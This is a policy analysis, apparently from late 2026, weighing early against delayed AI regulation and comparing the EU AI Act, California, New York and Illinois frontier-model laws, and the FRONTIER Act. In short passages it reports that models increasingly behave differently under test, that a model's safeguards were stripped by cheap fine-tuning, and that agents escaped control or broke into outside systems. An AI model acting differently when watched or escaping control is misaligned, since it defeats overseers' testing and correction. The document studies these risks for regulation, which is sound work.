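In the earlier example, 10,000 people a year each lose $20,000. Suppose a clumsy rule would prevent $100m of that harm a year at a cost of $80m, while a better one would prevent the same amount for $50m. Passing the clumsy rule now would gain society $20m a year, or $40m over a two-year wait for the better one. Legislators should pass it now if they will replace it after two years. If it would stay in force indefinitely, they should wait, because the better rule is worth $30m a year more and would make up the lost $40m within 16 months of taking effect.

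This weakens the case for leaving present harms to private rules. Ball's argument that nobody knows how to govern AI is less persuasive when the harm is visible, the main uncertainty is how to word a rule, and legislators can correct the wording later.

Before binding rules arrive, private standards can still reduce harm and help legislators learn what works. Standards for a hospital's transcription software might do both, but New York's hiring audits did little of either.

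Governments also have a head start on many ordinary harms. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues that AI, unlike space travel or the early internet, mostly speeds up and transforms activities that existing jurisdictions cover. Employment law, for instance, already applies to a biased hiring program, so a legislature may only need to make employers disclose what the program does, rather than invent a new field of law.

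### Reasons to wait

Opponents of early regulation often argue that the risks are speculative. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, quote an executive at a large technology company who wanted no regulation until there was "some meaningful harm that is actually happening". The break-ins of 2026 arguably meet that condition for AI agents that attack computer systems, but they provide much less evidence about whether a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon.

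A better version of the argument is that legislators may recognise a real danger but regulate the wrong thing. *Architecture Without an Architect?* notes that early attempts to regulate cyberspace sometimes reached too far. With AI, for example, a computing-power threshold made obsolete by cheaper training could impose expensive requirements on a harmless model while failing to cover a dangerous one.

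Even a well-aimed rule can do unnecessary harm. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses a model of regulatory markets to show that regulation which deters more unsafe behaviour is often also more likely to slow companies when risks are low.

Early rules can also entrench large companies. A fixed compliance cost of $20m a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20bn, but 20% for one that earns $100m. Exempting smaller developers would help, but a small company that built a very capable model could be as dangerous as a large one.

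Delaying rules doesn't necessarily protect competition, however, because the market may close while a government waits. *Both eyes open* warns that governments may learn little about new AI capabilities until those capabilities are entrenched, when it will probably be very difficult to influence who controls the market.

### Reasons to act early

The calculation assumed that a later rule would still work, which might not be true for some risks. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders does the most good before anyone knows how bad the disease is. By the time officials know much more, the disease has spread and closing borders achieves much less. The case for a strong intervention can therefore weaken even as the evidence for the danger improves.

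Developers cannot recall AI models that anyone can download, and users can remove their safeguards more easily than those of a model that runs on the developer's own computers, according to Bengio and colleagues. Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describe an experiment with a model that Meta had trained at an estimated cost of $5m. The model refused to explain how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. Researchers then spent about $200 on further training to remove its safeguards, after which it gave step-by-step advice. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that instructions are not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. But if a model did help with the hardest part, a law passed after its release could not retrieve the copies.

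Late rules have worked well against other harms. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began cleaning them up. Effective rules eventually followed because people understood the pollution well and the arguments for controlling it became easier to win as traffic grew. But waiting counts as a success only if the environment does not suddenly collapse or suffer irreversible damage in the meantime.

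The same article describes how nuclear power and civil aviation became much safer although their worst accidents were hard to predict. Both industries found risks easier to control than to foresee because they had relatively few facilities or standard designs, competent organisations ran them, and engineers could add several layers of protection so that one failure did not become a disaster.

Frontier AI currently has one of these advantages, because only a few companies build the most capable models, but this may not last. If Ball is right that many others will soon be able to do what only the leading developers can do now, a rule that would have to cover six companies today might later have to cover hundreds. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists diffuse and weakly defined technological capabilities among the hardest risks to manage. Governments may therefore have the most power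 over AI while they still know little about it, and they should use that power first for measures that don't depend on knowing exactly what a model can do.

Arbel and colleagues make a broader argument for precaution. They answer sceptics who call AI's risks uncertain by pointing out that its benefits are uncertain too. They suggest that when nobody can assign probabilities to a possible catastrophe, regulators could compare the worst outcome of each policy and choose the one whose worst outcome is least bad, a strategy known as "maximin".

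Maximin ignores how likely the worst outcome is. If *p* in the calculation were 0.1%, the loss would have to be about $50 trillion to justify acting now, but maximin would favour the rule even if the loss were much smaller. Strict rules can also have terrible worst cases, such as delaying a medical discovery that would have saved millions of lives. Arbel and colleagues sensibly limit the argument to catastrophic risks that are more than trivial, but a regulator needs at least a rough idea of the odds to identify those risks.

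### Rules that can change

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not think his dilemma was insurmountable. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can find mistakes quickly and undo them, both at little cost. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) likewise suggests keeping regulation flexible, or studying early how a technology might develop with and without particular rules.

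Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without predicting, at least roughly, how severe the mistakes will be. This is a fair criticism of Collingridge, who thought reliable prediction was impossible for a new technology. AI regulators are less ignorant than he supposed, since they know that stolen models and automated hacking are plausible dangers, even if they cannot say how likely a disaster is.

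A sunset clause makes a rule easier to undo by ending it on a set date unless legislators renew it. Legislators can also pass a law now that takes effect only when a stated trigger occurs, such as a test result or an incident. The table compares both options with the earlier choices. It assumes that the early rule's $10bn cost is spread evenly over five years, so two years cost $4bn. It also assumes that in 75% of cases the trigger brings the $5bn rule into force before the danger strikes.

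| Policy | Expected cost if the loss is $50bn | Expected cost if the loss is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule now | $10bn | $10bn |
| Wait two years, with a law ready | $1.5bn | $20.5bn |
| Wait two years, then take two more to pass a law | $2.3bn | $36.5bn |
| Rule now that expires after two years, then a better one if the danger is real | $4.5bn | $4.5bn |
| Law now that a trigger brings into force | $0.75bn | $5.5bn |

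Both compromises are cheaper than a permanent rule at either size of loss. But the table makes them look easier than they are.

A sunset clause saves little if companies spend most of the money for compliance in the first year, for instance on secure buildings. It also lets opponents win by doing nothing, because a deadlocked legislature would let the law expire even if the danger were real. Because a clean record is weak evidence of safety, legislators would need evidence other than two years without incidents to decide whether to renew the law.

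A trigger works only if someone notices the danger in time. When the loss is $1 trillion, the trigger has to work in 80% of cases to match the expiring rule. A 10% chance of it going off when the danger isn't real would add $450m to the expected cost.

A capability trigger would put the company safety frameworks described earlier into law, so that a developer could not move the threshold when it became inconvenient. But the developer usually runs the test and may lose money if the model crosses the threshold. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. They may therefore behave differently under test, and tests could miss dangerous capabilities. A capability trigger therefore needs outside testers and should not be the only trigger.

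An incident trigger depends on what a system has done. The attack on Hugging Face would have met a condition that an AI agent broke into an outside organisation's computers without permission, but probably not a condition of 50 deaths or $1bn of damage. Legislators who want a warning should choose near misses as triggers, because a trigger that requires mass casualties would come too late to protect the victims. Even a sensitive trigger would fail if the first incident were the catastrophe.

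### Principles before detailed rules

Legislators can also bring a law into force now but leave the details for later. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes first requiring frontier developers to follow broad principles, such as keeping risks at an acceptable level. Before releasing a model, a developer might have to submit a "safety case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough. Regulators and independent experts would closely monitor compliance. As everyone learned which practices worked, regulators would replace more of the principles with specific rules.

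Broad principles suit a field in which safety practices change quickly. A rule requiring a particular training method could soon be obsolete, and would discourage companies from inventing a better one. But broad principles are harder to enforce. A developer with weak tests could claim in good faith that its risks were acceptable, and a regulator would have to explain why they were not.

Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. This is plausible, since finding a flaw in a safety case is usually easier than writing a good one, but an official who knew little about testing might miss the flaw. Schuett and colleagues accept this and want governments to build expertise urgently. Until governments do, a principles-based law would leave much of the decision to developers.

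Regulators can also start with concrete rules and move towards principles later. American nuclear regulation largely did this, and the regulator's own experts wrote the early rules. Schuett and colleagues say a more detailed approach might be better for AI too if some of their assumptions proved wrong.

They also find that the right amount of detail varies between requirements. Rules on preventing misuse should stay broad for now, because the best techniques keep changing. Reporting duties can be specific straight away, because a regulator can list the information it wants about a model without knowing how to make the model safe, and regulators routinely collect information.

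Reporting duties are therefore the easiest rules to justify early. They burden developers less than a pause or a licence would, and a legislature can drop a useless reporting question without much harm. They also provide the evidence that triggers and sunset reviews need. But a developer could report a dangerous test result and release the model the next day unless the government also had the power to intervene. For catastrophic risks, a reporting duty and a standby power to halt a release belong in the same early law, while detailed testing requirements can wait until researchers have better tests.

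### Do rules for present harms help with later ones?

Dealing with ordinary risks can also help prepare for catastrophic ones. Arbel and colleagues argue that legislators who have passed laws against present harms can amend those laws to deal with new dangers instead of starting from nothing. Lawsuits over small failures can expose a faulty system before it causes widespread damage. If the law already requires the government to screen models before release, officials are also more likely to spot a dangerous one.

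They think concern about catastrophe can in turn win support for rules against discrimination and privacy violations. On this view, people who worry about present harms and those who worry about future ones are natural allies. Arnold and Toner make a similar political argument, blaming the feud between the two camps for helping industry lobbyists, who oppose both.

Arnold and Toner list measures that both camps could support:

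- Governments would hire more AI experts and fund research into measuring what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are.
- Independent auditors would check AI systems, under a government body like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Federal agencies could start by requiring certification for some of the AI they buy.
- A public system would track AI incidents, and developers of high-stakes systems would have to disclose more about them.
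- The law would make clear who is liable when AI causes harm.

Neither argument includes much evidence that regulatory capacity carries over from one kind of harm to the other. Arbel and colleagues mainly offer an analogy with climate change, where people who recognise the long-term danger are also likely to recognise present damage. That concerns public opinion more than regulators' skills. A badly run agency may also learn little. New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law suggests that passing a law does not automatically create a competent regulator.

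Incident reporting is a good test of the argument because it should help with both kinds of harm. The same office could collect reports of chatbots that encouraged self-harm and of agents that escaped during testing. It would need investigators who understand AI, a legal right to see company records, and a way to notice when several reports have the same cause. Handling common incidents would give staff practice that better prepared them for a rare, dangerous one.

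Two parts of the system would not transfer so easily. The office would receive thousands of consumer complaints a year and perhaps a handful of near misses, so it would need a separate, faster route for the near misses. It would also have to keep them more confidential. A public database of faulty chatbots helps customers, but Schuett and colleagues warn that publishing some weaknesses in AI models could be harmful, partly because it is often unclear how to fix them. The shared office still seems worthwhile, since its powers and its staff's knowledge would serve both purposes.

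Protecting model weights from theft is a harder case. Criminals could use a stolen model for ordinary fraud or deepfakes, but they can already do much of that with models anyone can download. The main reason to require strong security is to keep the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists and hostile governments. A thief with the weights can bypass the developer's safeguards and avoid nearly all the cost of training.

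Rules for hiring software or children's chatbots would do little to prepare a government for this. Recalculating selection rates does not teach an inspector how a foreign intelligence service recruits an employee or breaks into a data centre. Existing AI laws might help a little by defining which companies count as developers and giving officials a right to inspect them. The expertise would have to come from elsewhere, and Schuett and colleagues point to national security specialists, who know about sophisticated attackers and have already helped make fairly specific guidance possible.

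Governments also have little reason to delay security rules. Officials don't need to know exactly how dangerous a model is to know that a stolen copy can't be recovered, and they can start from established cybersecurity practices. Schuett and colleagues would still leave some flexibility in the requirements, because attacks on AI systems are new and the defences are largely untested. A government can set minimum requirements now and revise them as defences improve, without waiting for the regulators of present harms to gain more experience.

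## How do the laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 divide the work?

Several governments have chosen which AI rules to adopt now and which to leave for later. In 2025 and 2026, the EU began applying its AI Act, three American states passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and members of Congress wrote bills that would override parts of the state laws. The table shows the status of the main laws and proposals in early December 2026.

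| Law or proposal | Harms covered | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Who can stop a system | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: banned uses | Social scoring, harmful manipulation and other listed practices | EU legislators | National authorities | National authorities | February 2025 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | Harm to health, safety and rights, for example in hiring | EU legislators set duties, and private bodies write the technical details | Usually the provider itself | National authorities | December 2027 or August 2028 |
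| EU AI Act: most capable general-purpose models | "Systemic" risks, including catastrophes | EU legislators, with a voluntary code by independent experts | The developer, outside evaluators and the European Commission | The Commission | Duties from August 2025, Commission powers from August 2026 |
| Take It Down Act (US) | Sexual images published without consent | Congress | Victims and the Federal Trade Commission | Nobody, but platforms must remove the image | May 2025, with platform duties from May 2026 |
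| California SB 1119 | Harm to children from companion chatbots | State legislators | Private auditors, every year | Prosecutors, by going to court | Signed in 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Each developer | The developer | Nobody, but the state can seek fines | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Each developer | The developer and a new state office | Nobody, but the state can seek fines | January 2027 |
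| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | Each developer | Private auditors, every year | Nobody | Audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Any risk from AI | The state sets criteria for auditors, not for AI systems | Private auditors, if a company wants an audit | Nobody | Criteria due by May 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk | Each developer, above a federal minimum | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | The Secretary of Commerce | Not passed |
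| Anthropic's draft bill | Catastrophic risk | Each developer | Private evaluators registered with the government | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Not introduced |

### Europe's bans, standards and codes

The AI Act bans some uses of AI that cause harm now. Since February 2025, nobody in the EU may use AI to manipulate people in ways likely to cause significant harm, or build a facial recognition database by scraping photographs from the internet. With narrow exceptions, employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions. The authorities can fine a company that breaks a ban up to €35m or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

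The EU AI Act also regulates uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education. The vendor of a hiring program will have to manage its risks, use suitable data, keep records and let people oversee it. The Act describes these duties in general terms, and two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the technical standards. Regulators presume that a vendor who follows an approved standard has met the matching legal duty, and the vendor can then check its own program without an outside auditor. New York City's hiring law, by contrast, requires an outside audit but does not require any improvement to the program.

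The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties, partly because the private standards were late. Most of the duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the amending law took effect on 27 July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, and 2 December 2027 for other high-risk AI. The same law bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

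Supporters of private standards usually argue that they are faster than legislation. Here the legislators finished their work in 2024 but then had to delay the rules that relied on technical standards, because the standards bodies had not finished writing those standards. A ban on a named practice did not depend on a technical standard, so it could start within months.

The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice explains how to comply. Independent experts drafted it after consulting about a thousand companies, researchers and other groups. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The Act still applies to companies that do not sign. The code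 generally calls for outside evaluators to test these models, but it makes exceptions, for instance when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine developers up to €15m or 3% of turnover. Developers do not need its approval before a release, so it would usually find a problem only after people had started using the model. The EU AI Act is still the only law in the table already in force that lets a public body take a frontier model off the market because of a catastrophic risk.

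### Three states let developers write the rules

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to developers with over $500m in annual revenue. According to Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, these developers must publish how they use recognised standards, report on each new frontier model before releasing it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger to the public is imminent.

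The Stanford article argues that SB 53 requires companies to describe their precautions but not to prove that they work. The law does not define an adequate risk assessment or stop a developer from releasing a model that fails one. SB 1047, a 2024 bill that was vetoed, would have stopped such a release. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1m per violation, which is 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20bn a year. People harmed by a violation cannot sue under SB 53.

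SB 53 is stronger than a voluntary safety framework in one respect, because a developer must comply with the framework it publishes. Before the law, a company that quietly ignored its own threshold risked only embarrassment. But the company still chooses the threshold and can change it if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause without breaking the law.

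California's definition of a serious incident also proved too narrow. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that in September 2026 the governor asked advisers to consider extending the definition to cases in which a developer loses control of a model, such as the Hugging Face attack. Developers may therefore not have had to report that attack, the best-known AI incident of the year.

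New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes before signing the act, and the final version omits the ban.

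Illinois went further on checking compliance. According to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Illinois's SB 315 requires a developer with more than $500m in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year and give it all the materials it reasonably needs. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any significant departures and assesses the company's internal controls. State officials can see the full report, and the public gets a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

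The Illinois audit mostly checks whether a company followed its own plan. Suppose a developer's framework calls for a biological weapons test with two groups of 40 volunteers. The auditor could confirm that 80 people took part and that managers read the results, but would not have to decide whether 40 per group was enough, although the earlier example showed how unreliable such a small test can be.

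### How California's SB 813 lost its liability shield

California tried to require outside audits before Illinois did. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an early version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an auditor every year. Legislators removed that requirement, along with audit requirements in bills on companion chatbots and on bias in health care. By July 2026 the state had not enacted any law requiring AI audits. Business groups argued that hardly any qualified auditors existed, and that nobody had set standards for their work or penalties for misconduct.

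SB 813 began as a way to create such auditors. Under the March 2025 version, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), the attorney general would approve private certifiers. The attorney general could reject a certifier's plan but not amend it. A developer with a certified model would have a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

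The committee's staff objected that immunity weakens the incentive to take care and leaves injured people to bear losses others caused. They also pointed out that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, said only a handful of organisations were qualified to be certifiers and counted itself among them. The California Chamber of Commerce and the state's consumer lawyers, who seldom agree about liability, both opposed the bill.

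Legislators weakened the bill's protection from lawsuits in stages. By May 2025, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025), a certificate only created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The January 2026 version, described in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), replaced the certifiers with independent verification organisations, added a state commission on AI safety standards, and contained no protection from lawsuits. In July an Assembly committee added the clause that is now law, under which an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

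Suppose a certified chatbot gives financial advice that costs a customer $20,000. Under the first version, the developer could have won by showing the court its certificate, even if it had been careless. Under the second, the customer could have won with enough evidence of carelessness. Under the enacted law, the court can weigh the audit along with the other evidence. The clause refers to the audit having taken place, not to its findings, so judges will have to work out how much a critical report should count against the company. Mondaq also considers the wording unclear.

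Under the enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit to develop or sell AI in California. The text also drops the proposed seven-member commission. The Chamber of Commerce had argued that no seven people could know enough to set standards for every use of AI. A state agency will decide who qualifies as a verifier, but not how safe an AI system should be. The company under assessment can still pay its verifier, provided that the fee does not depend on the result. This condition rules out the most blatant bribery, but the verifier still has a conflict of interest because the company it assesses is also its client.

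AB 1405, signed on the same day, regulates auditors more strictly. From January 2029, anyone in California who sells audits of whether a company's AI controls meet state law must register. Auditors must keep their records for ten years and may not review their own earlier work. They may not assign an audit to anyone who was responsible for its subject at the company within the past 12 months. The agency can cancel the registration of an auditor that breaks the rules.

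The two laws regulate the people who check AI before the state has decided what most of them must check. BSA, a trade group for software companies, wants legislators to establish where independent verification is needed before they build a system to govern the verifiers. But legislators had already tried requiring audits first, and companies replied that nobody was competent to do them. California could reasonably register auditors now, so long as it later requires audits where they matter.

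### What California's experts recommended

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September 2026, nine days after the two laws. The order moved the deadline for the verifiers' criteria forward from January 2028 to May 2027. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives 1 December 2027 as the deadline for the auditors' registry. Newsom also asked a group of experts, including Hadfield, whether verifiers should work inside frontier laboratories and whether developers should have to install a "kill switch". The order does not require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

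Newsom published the group's recommendations on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing while developers train, build and release their models. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

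CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license verifiers, be able to revoke their licences, and consider assigning verifiers to companies. Developers would have to report a critical incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days, demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research.

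These proposals would fix the main weakness of SB 53, which lets each company set its own standard. They closely resemble Hadfield's existing views, but she helped write them, so they don't independently support her position. They are also far from becoming law. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December, and Xavier Becerra will be governor by the time any of them reach him. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, although it would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

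### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out how its duties grow with the size of the developer:

- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks.
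- A company that had also earned over $50m and spent at least $1bn on AI development in the past three years would write a safety framework and hire an auditor every year.
- A company with over $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn of such spending would also keep a federally licensed verifier.

The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework, as in Illinois, while the verifier would judge whether the framework and the safeguards were good enough. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. Fines for breaking these duties could reach $1m per violation per day.

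The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats a model as "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A model that brought $10bn of benefits a year but carried a 1% annual chance of a $500bn accident could pass, because its expected loss would be $5bn a year. Many people would reject that gamble, particularly if the benefits went to the developer's customers and the losses to everyone else. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for the assessment, but a private verifier would do much of the weighing of benefits against risk. The bill therefore only partly fits the strict version of the claim, in which government decides how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

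The bill deals better with lenient verifiers. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless it could show that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Verifiers would therefore have a strong reason to report problems in writing. As in other licensing schemes, the threat of losing a licence works only if officials can detect poor work.

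Another provision could weaken the law as the technology improves, because it would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If more efficient training made the computing threshold obsolete, only Congress could lower it.

### Who could order a halt?

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that discovered an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of the model with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only if the secretary found that the danger remained. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost the developer $10m a day.

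Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could seek a halt, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that a model posed a near-term risk of catastrophe. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The draft would cover companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500m a year from AI or spend more than $1bn a year on AI research. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require outside evaluators to report an imminent danger within 72 hours.

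Judges can grant emergency orders quickly, so requiring a court order might add only a few days, though that delay could matter if a model was already attacking computer systems. The requirement would also make it harder for a president to use safety as a pretext for punishing a company, which is a reasonable concern after the government's disputed order against Fable 5. Anthropic, the target of that order, has its own interest in the change. Both bills would prevent other federal agencies from using a separate procedure to halt a model on the same grounds.

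The draft is narrower than what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in June. He wrote that governments should block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can with aircraft. Under the draft, a model could fail an evaluation badly and stay on sale unless the danger was catastrophic and imminent.

Neither proposal is close to becoming law. Anthropic's was still a private draft in early November. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is instead rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early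 January will have to start again.

Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but a Republican president will be able to veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order shutdowns after certain catastrophic incidents. Two more bills would make it easier to sue over hacking by AI agents.

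### A federal ceiling or a federal floor?

Much of the debate in Congress has been over whether federal AI rules should replace state ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" laws. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override burdensome state laws, rely on industry-led standards and existing agencies, and create no new federal AI regulator, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026).

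The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. For three years, the draft would have blocked state laws on how companies develop AI models, while states kept their powers over how people use them (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that this would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling". A letter from 203 state legislators warned that technology companies would use the provision to challenge state laws in court.

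The July bill was narrower and would have stopped states from placing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Those are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, so the bill would still have displaced much of all three. States could have kept their laws on child protection and on how businesses use AI.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline that changes this to "floor preemption", which would override only weaker state laws. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

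If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, California could still require a report within 48 hours. But if another state required reports within 24 hours and covered only half as many kinds of incident, someone would have to decide whether that law was more protective overall. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) identifies this as an open question, and litigation over it could last years.

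A floor also leaves companies facing different rules in different states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600bn by 2035. About $561bn of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the group assumes rather than demonstrates.

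The complaint is stronger against the child-safety laws than against the frontier laws. A small company that sells chatbots nationwide might struggle to follow many different child-safety rules. The frontier laws apply mainly to a few companies with large legal departments, and the three states have largely copied one another. A developer that prepared for an Illinois audit would already have done most of the work that California and New York require.

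### Fiefia's division between Washington and the states

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, has proposed that states handle children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. His split resembles the one in this report, but he would use public law for both kinds of harm instead of leaving problems such as deepfakes to a standards body.

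There are good reasons for his arrangement. A family harmed by a chatbot can go to its own state's courts and attorney general, and states can try different rules without much danger to one another. But states are poorly placed to manage a catastrophe. A strict law in Utah would not protect Utah's residents from a model trained and released elsewhere, and a state has no intelligence agency to warn it about terrorists.

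Fiefia still introduced a state bill, HB 286, that would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state. A Utah House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a primary that June and plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session. He doubts that Congress will pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. If he is right, his division would leave catastrophic risk to a federal government that has not yet legislated on it, which explains why he wants Utah to act in the meantime.

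### Do the laws follow the proposed split?

Legislators have often done the reverse of what the claim recommends. They have banned some practices that cause harm now, but for catastrophic risks they mostly let developers write their own frameworks and rely on private auditors to check them. The Take It Down Act covers sexual deepfakes, and California has imposed a five-year ban on toys with AI companion chatbots. California's first compulsory AI audits are for child safety, not catastrophic risk.

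This division partly reflects what legislators know. They can describe a nude deepfake or a talking toy in a sentence, and grieving parents can testify about what chatbots did to their children, but legislators cannot yet write a test that shows whether a model would help a terrorist. Disclosure and audits let them act without such a test. Companies have also lobbied hard against anything that could delay a release, often successfully, as with SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act.

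Discrimination fits the claim better, because governments have delayed or weakened their rules on it. Europe has postponed its hiring rules. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it had taken effect, with one based mainly on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version removed important testing requirements. Legislators in both places retreated because the rules were difficult to write and companies objected to the cost, not because they had concluded that private standards were already protecting job applicants.

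The claim is compatible with private checks on catastrophic risk if a public body sets the standard, companies cannot opt out, and someone can stop a dangerous system. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are compulsory, but they let the developer set the standard and give nobody the power to stop a release. Illinois adds an outside check but leaves both gaps in place. The FRONTIER Act would create a federal minimum and a power to halt dangerous systems, and California's experts would go further by having the state write the standard. In the meantime, the federal government might use emergency powers again, as it did against Fable 5.

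The thresholds also leave out many serious harms. An AI agent that did $900m of damage would fall short of the $1bn threshold for catastrophe in most of these laws and bills, and a ban on deepfakes or unsafe toys wouldn't cover it either. The main remedy for that kind of harm is still an ordinary lawsuit. In the week that Newsom published his experts' recommendations, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, CalMatters reported. The case may show how well existing law deals with harms too large for a private certifier to manage but too small to count as catastrophes.
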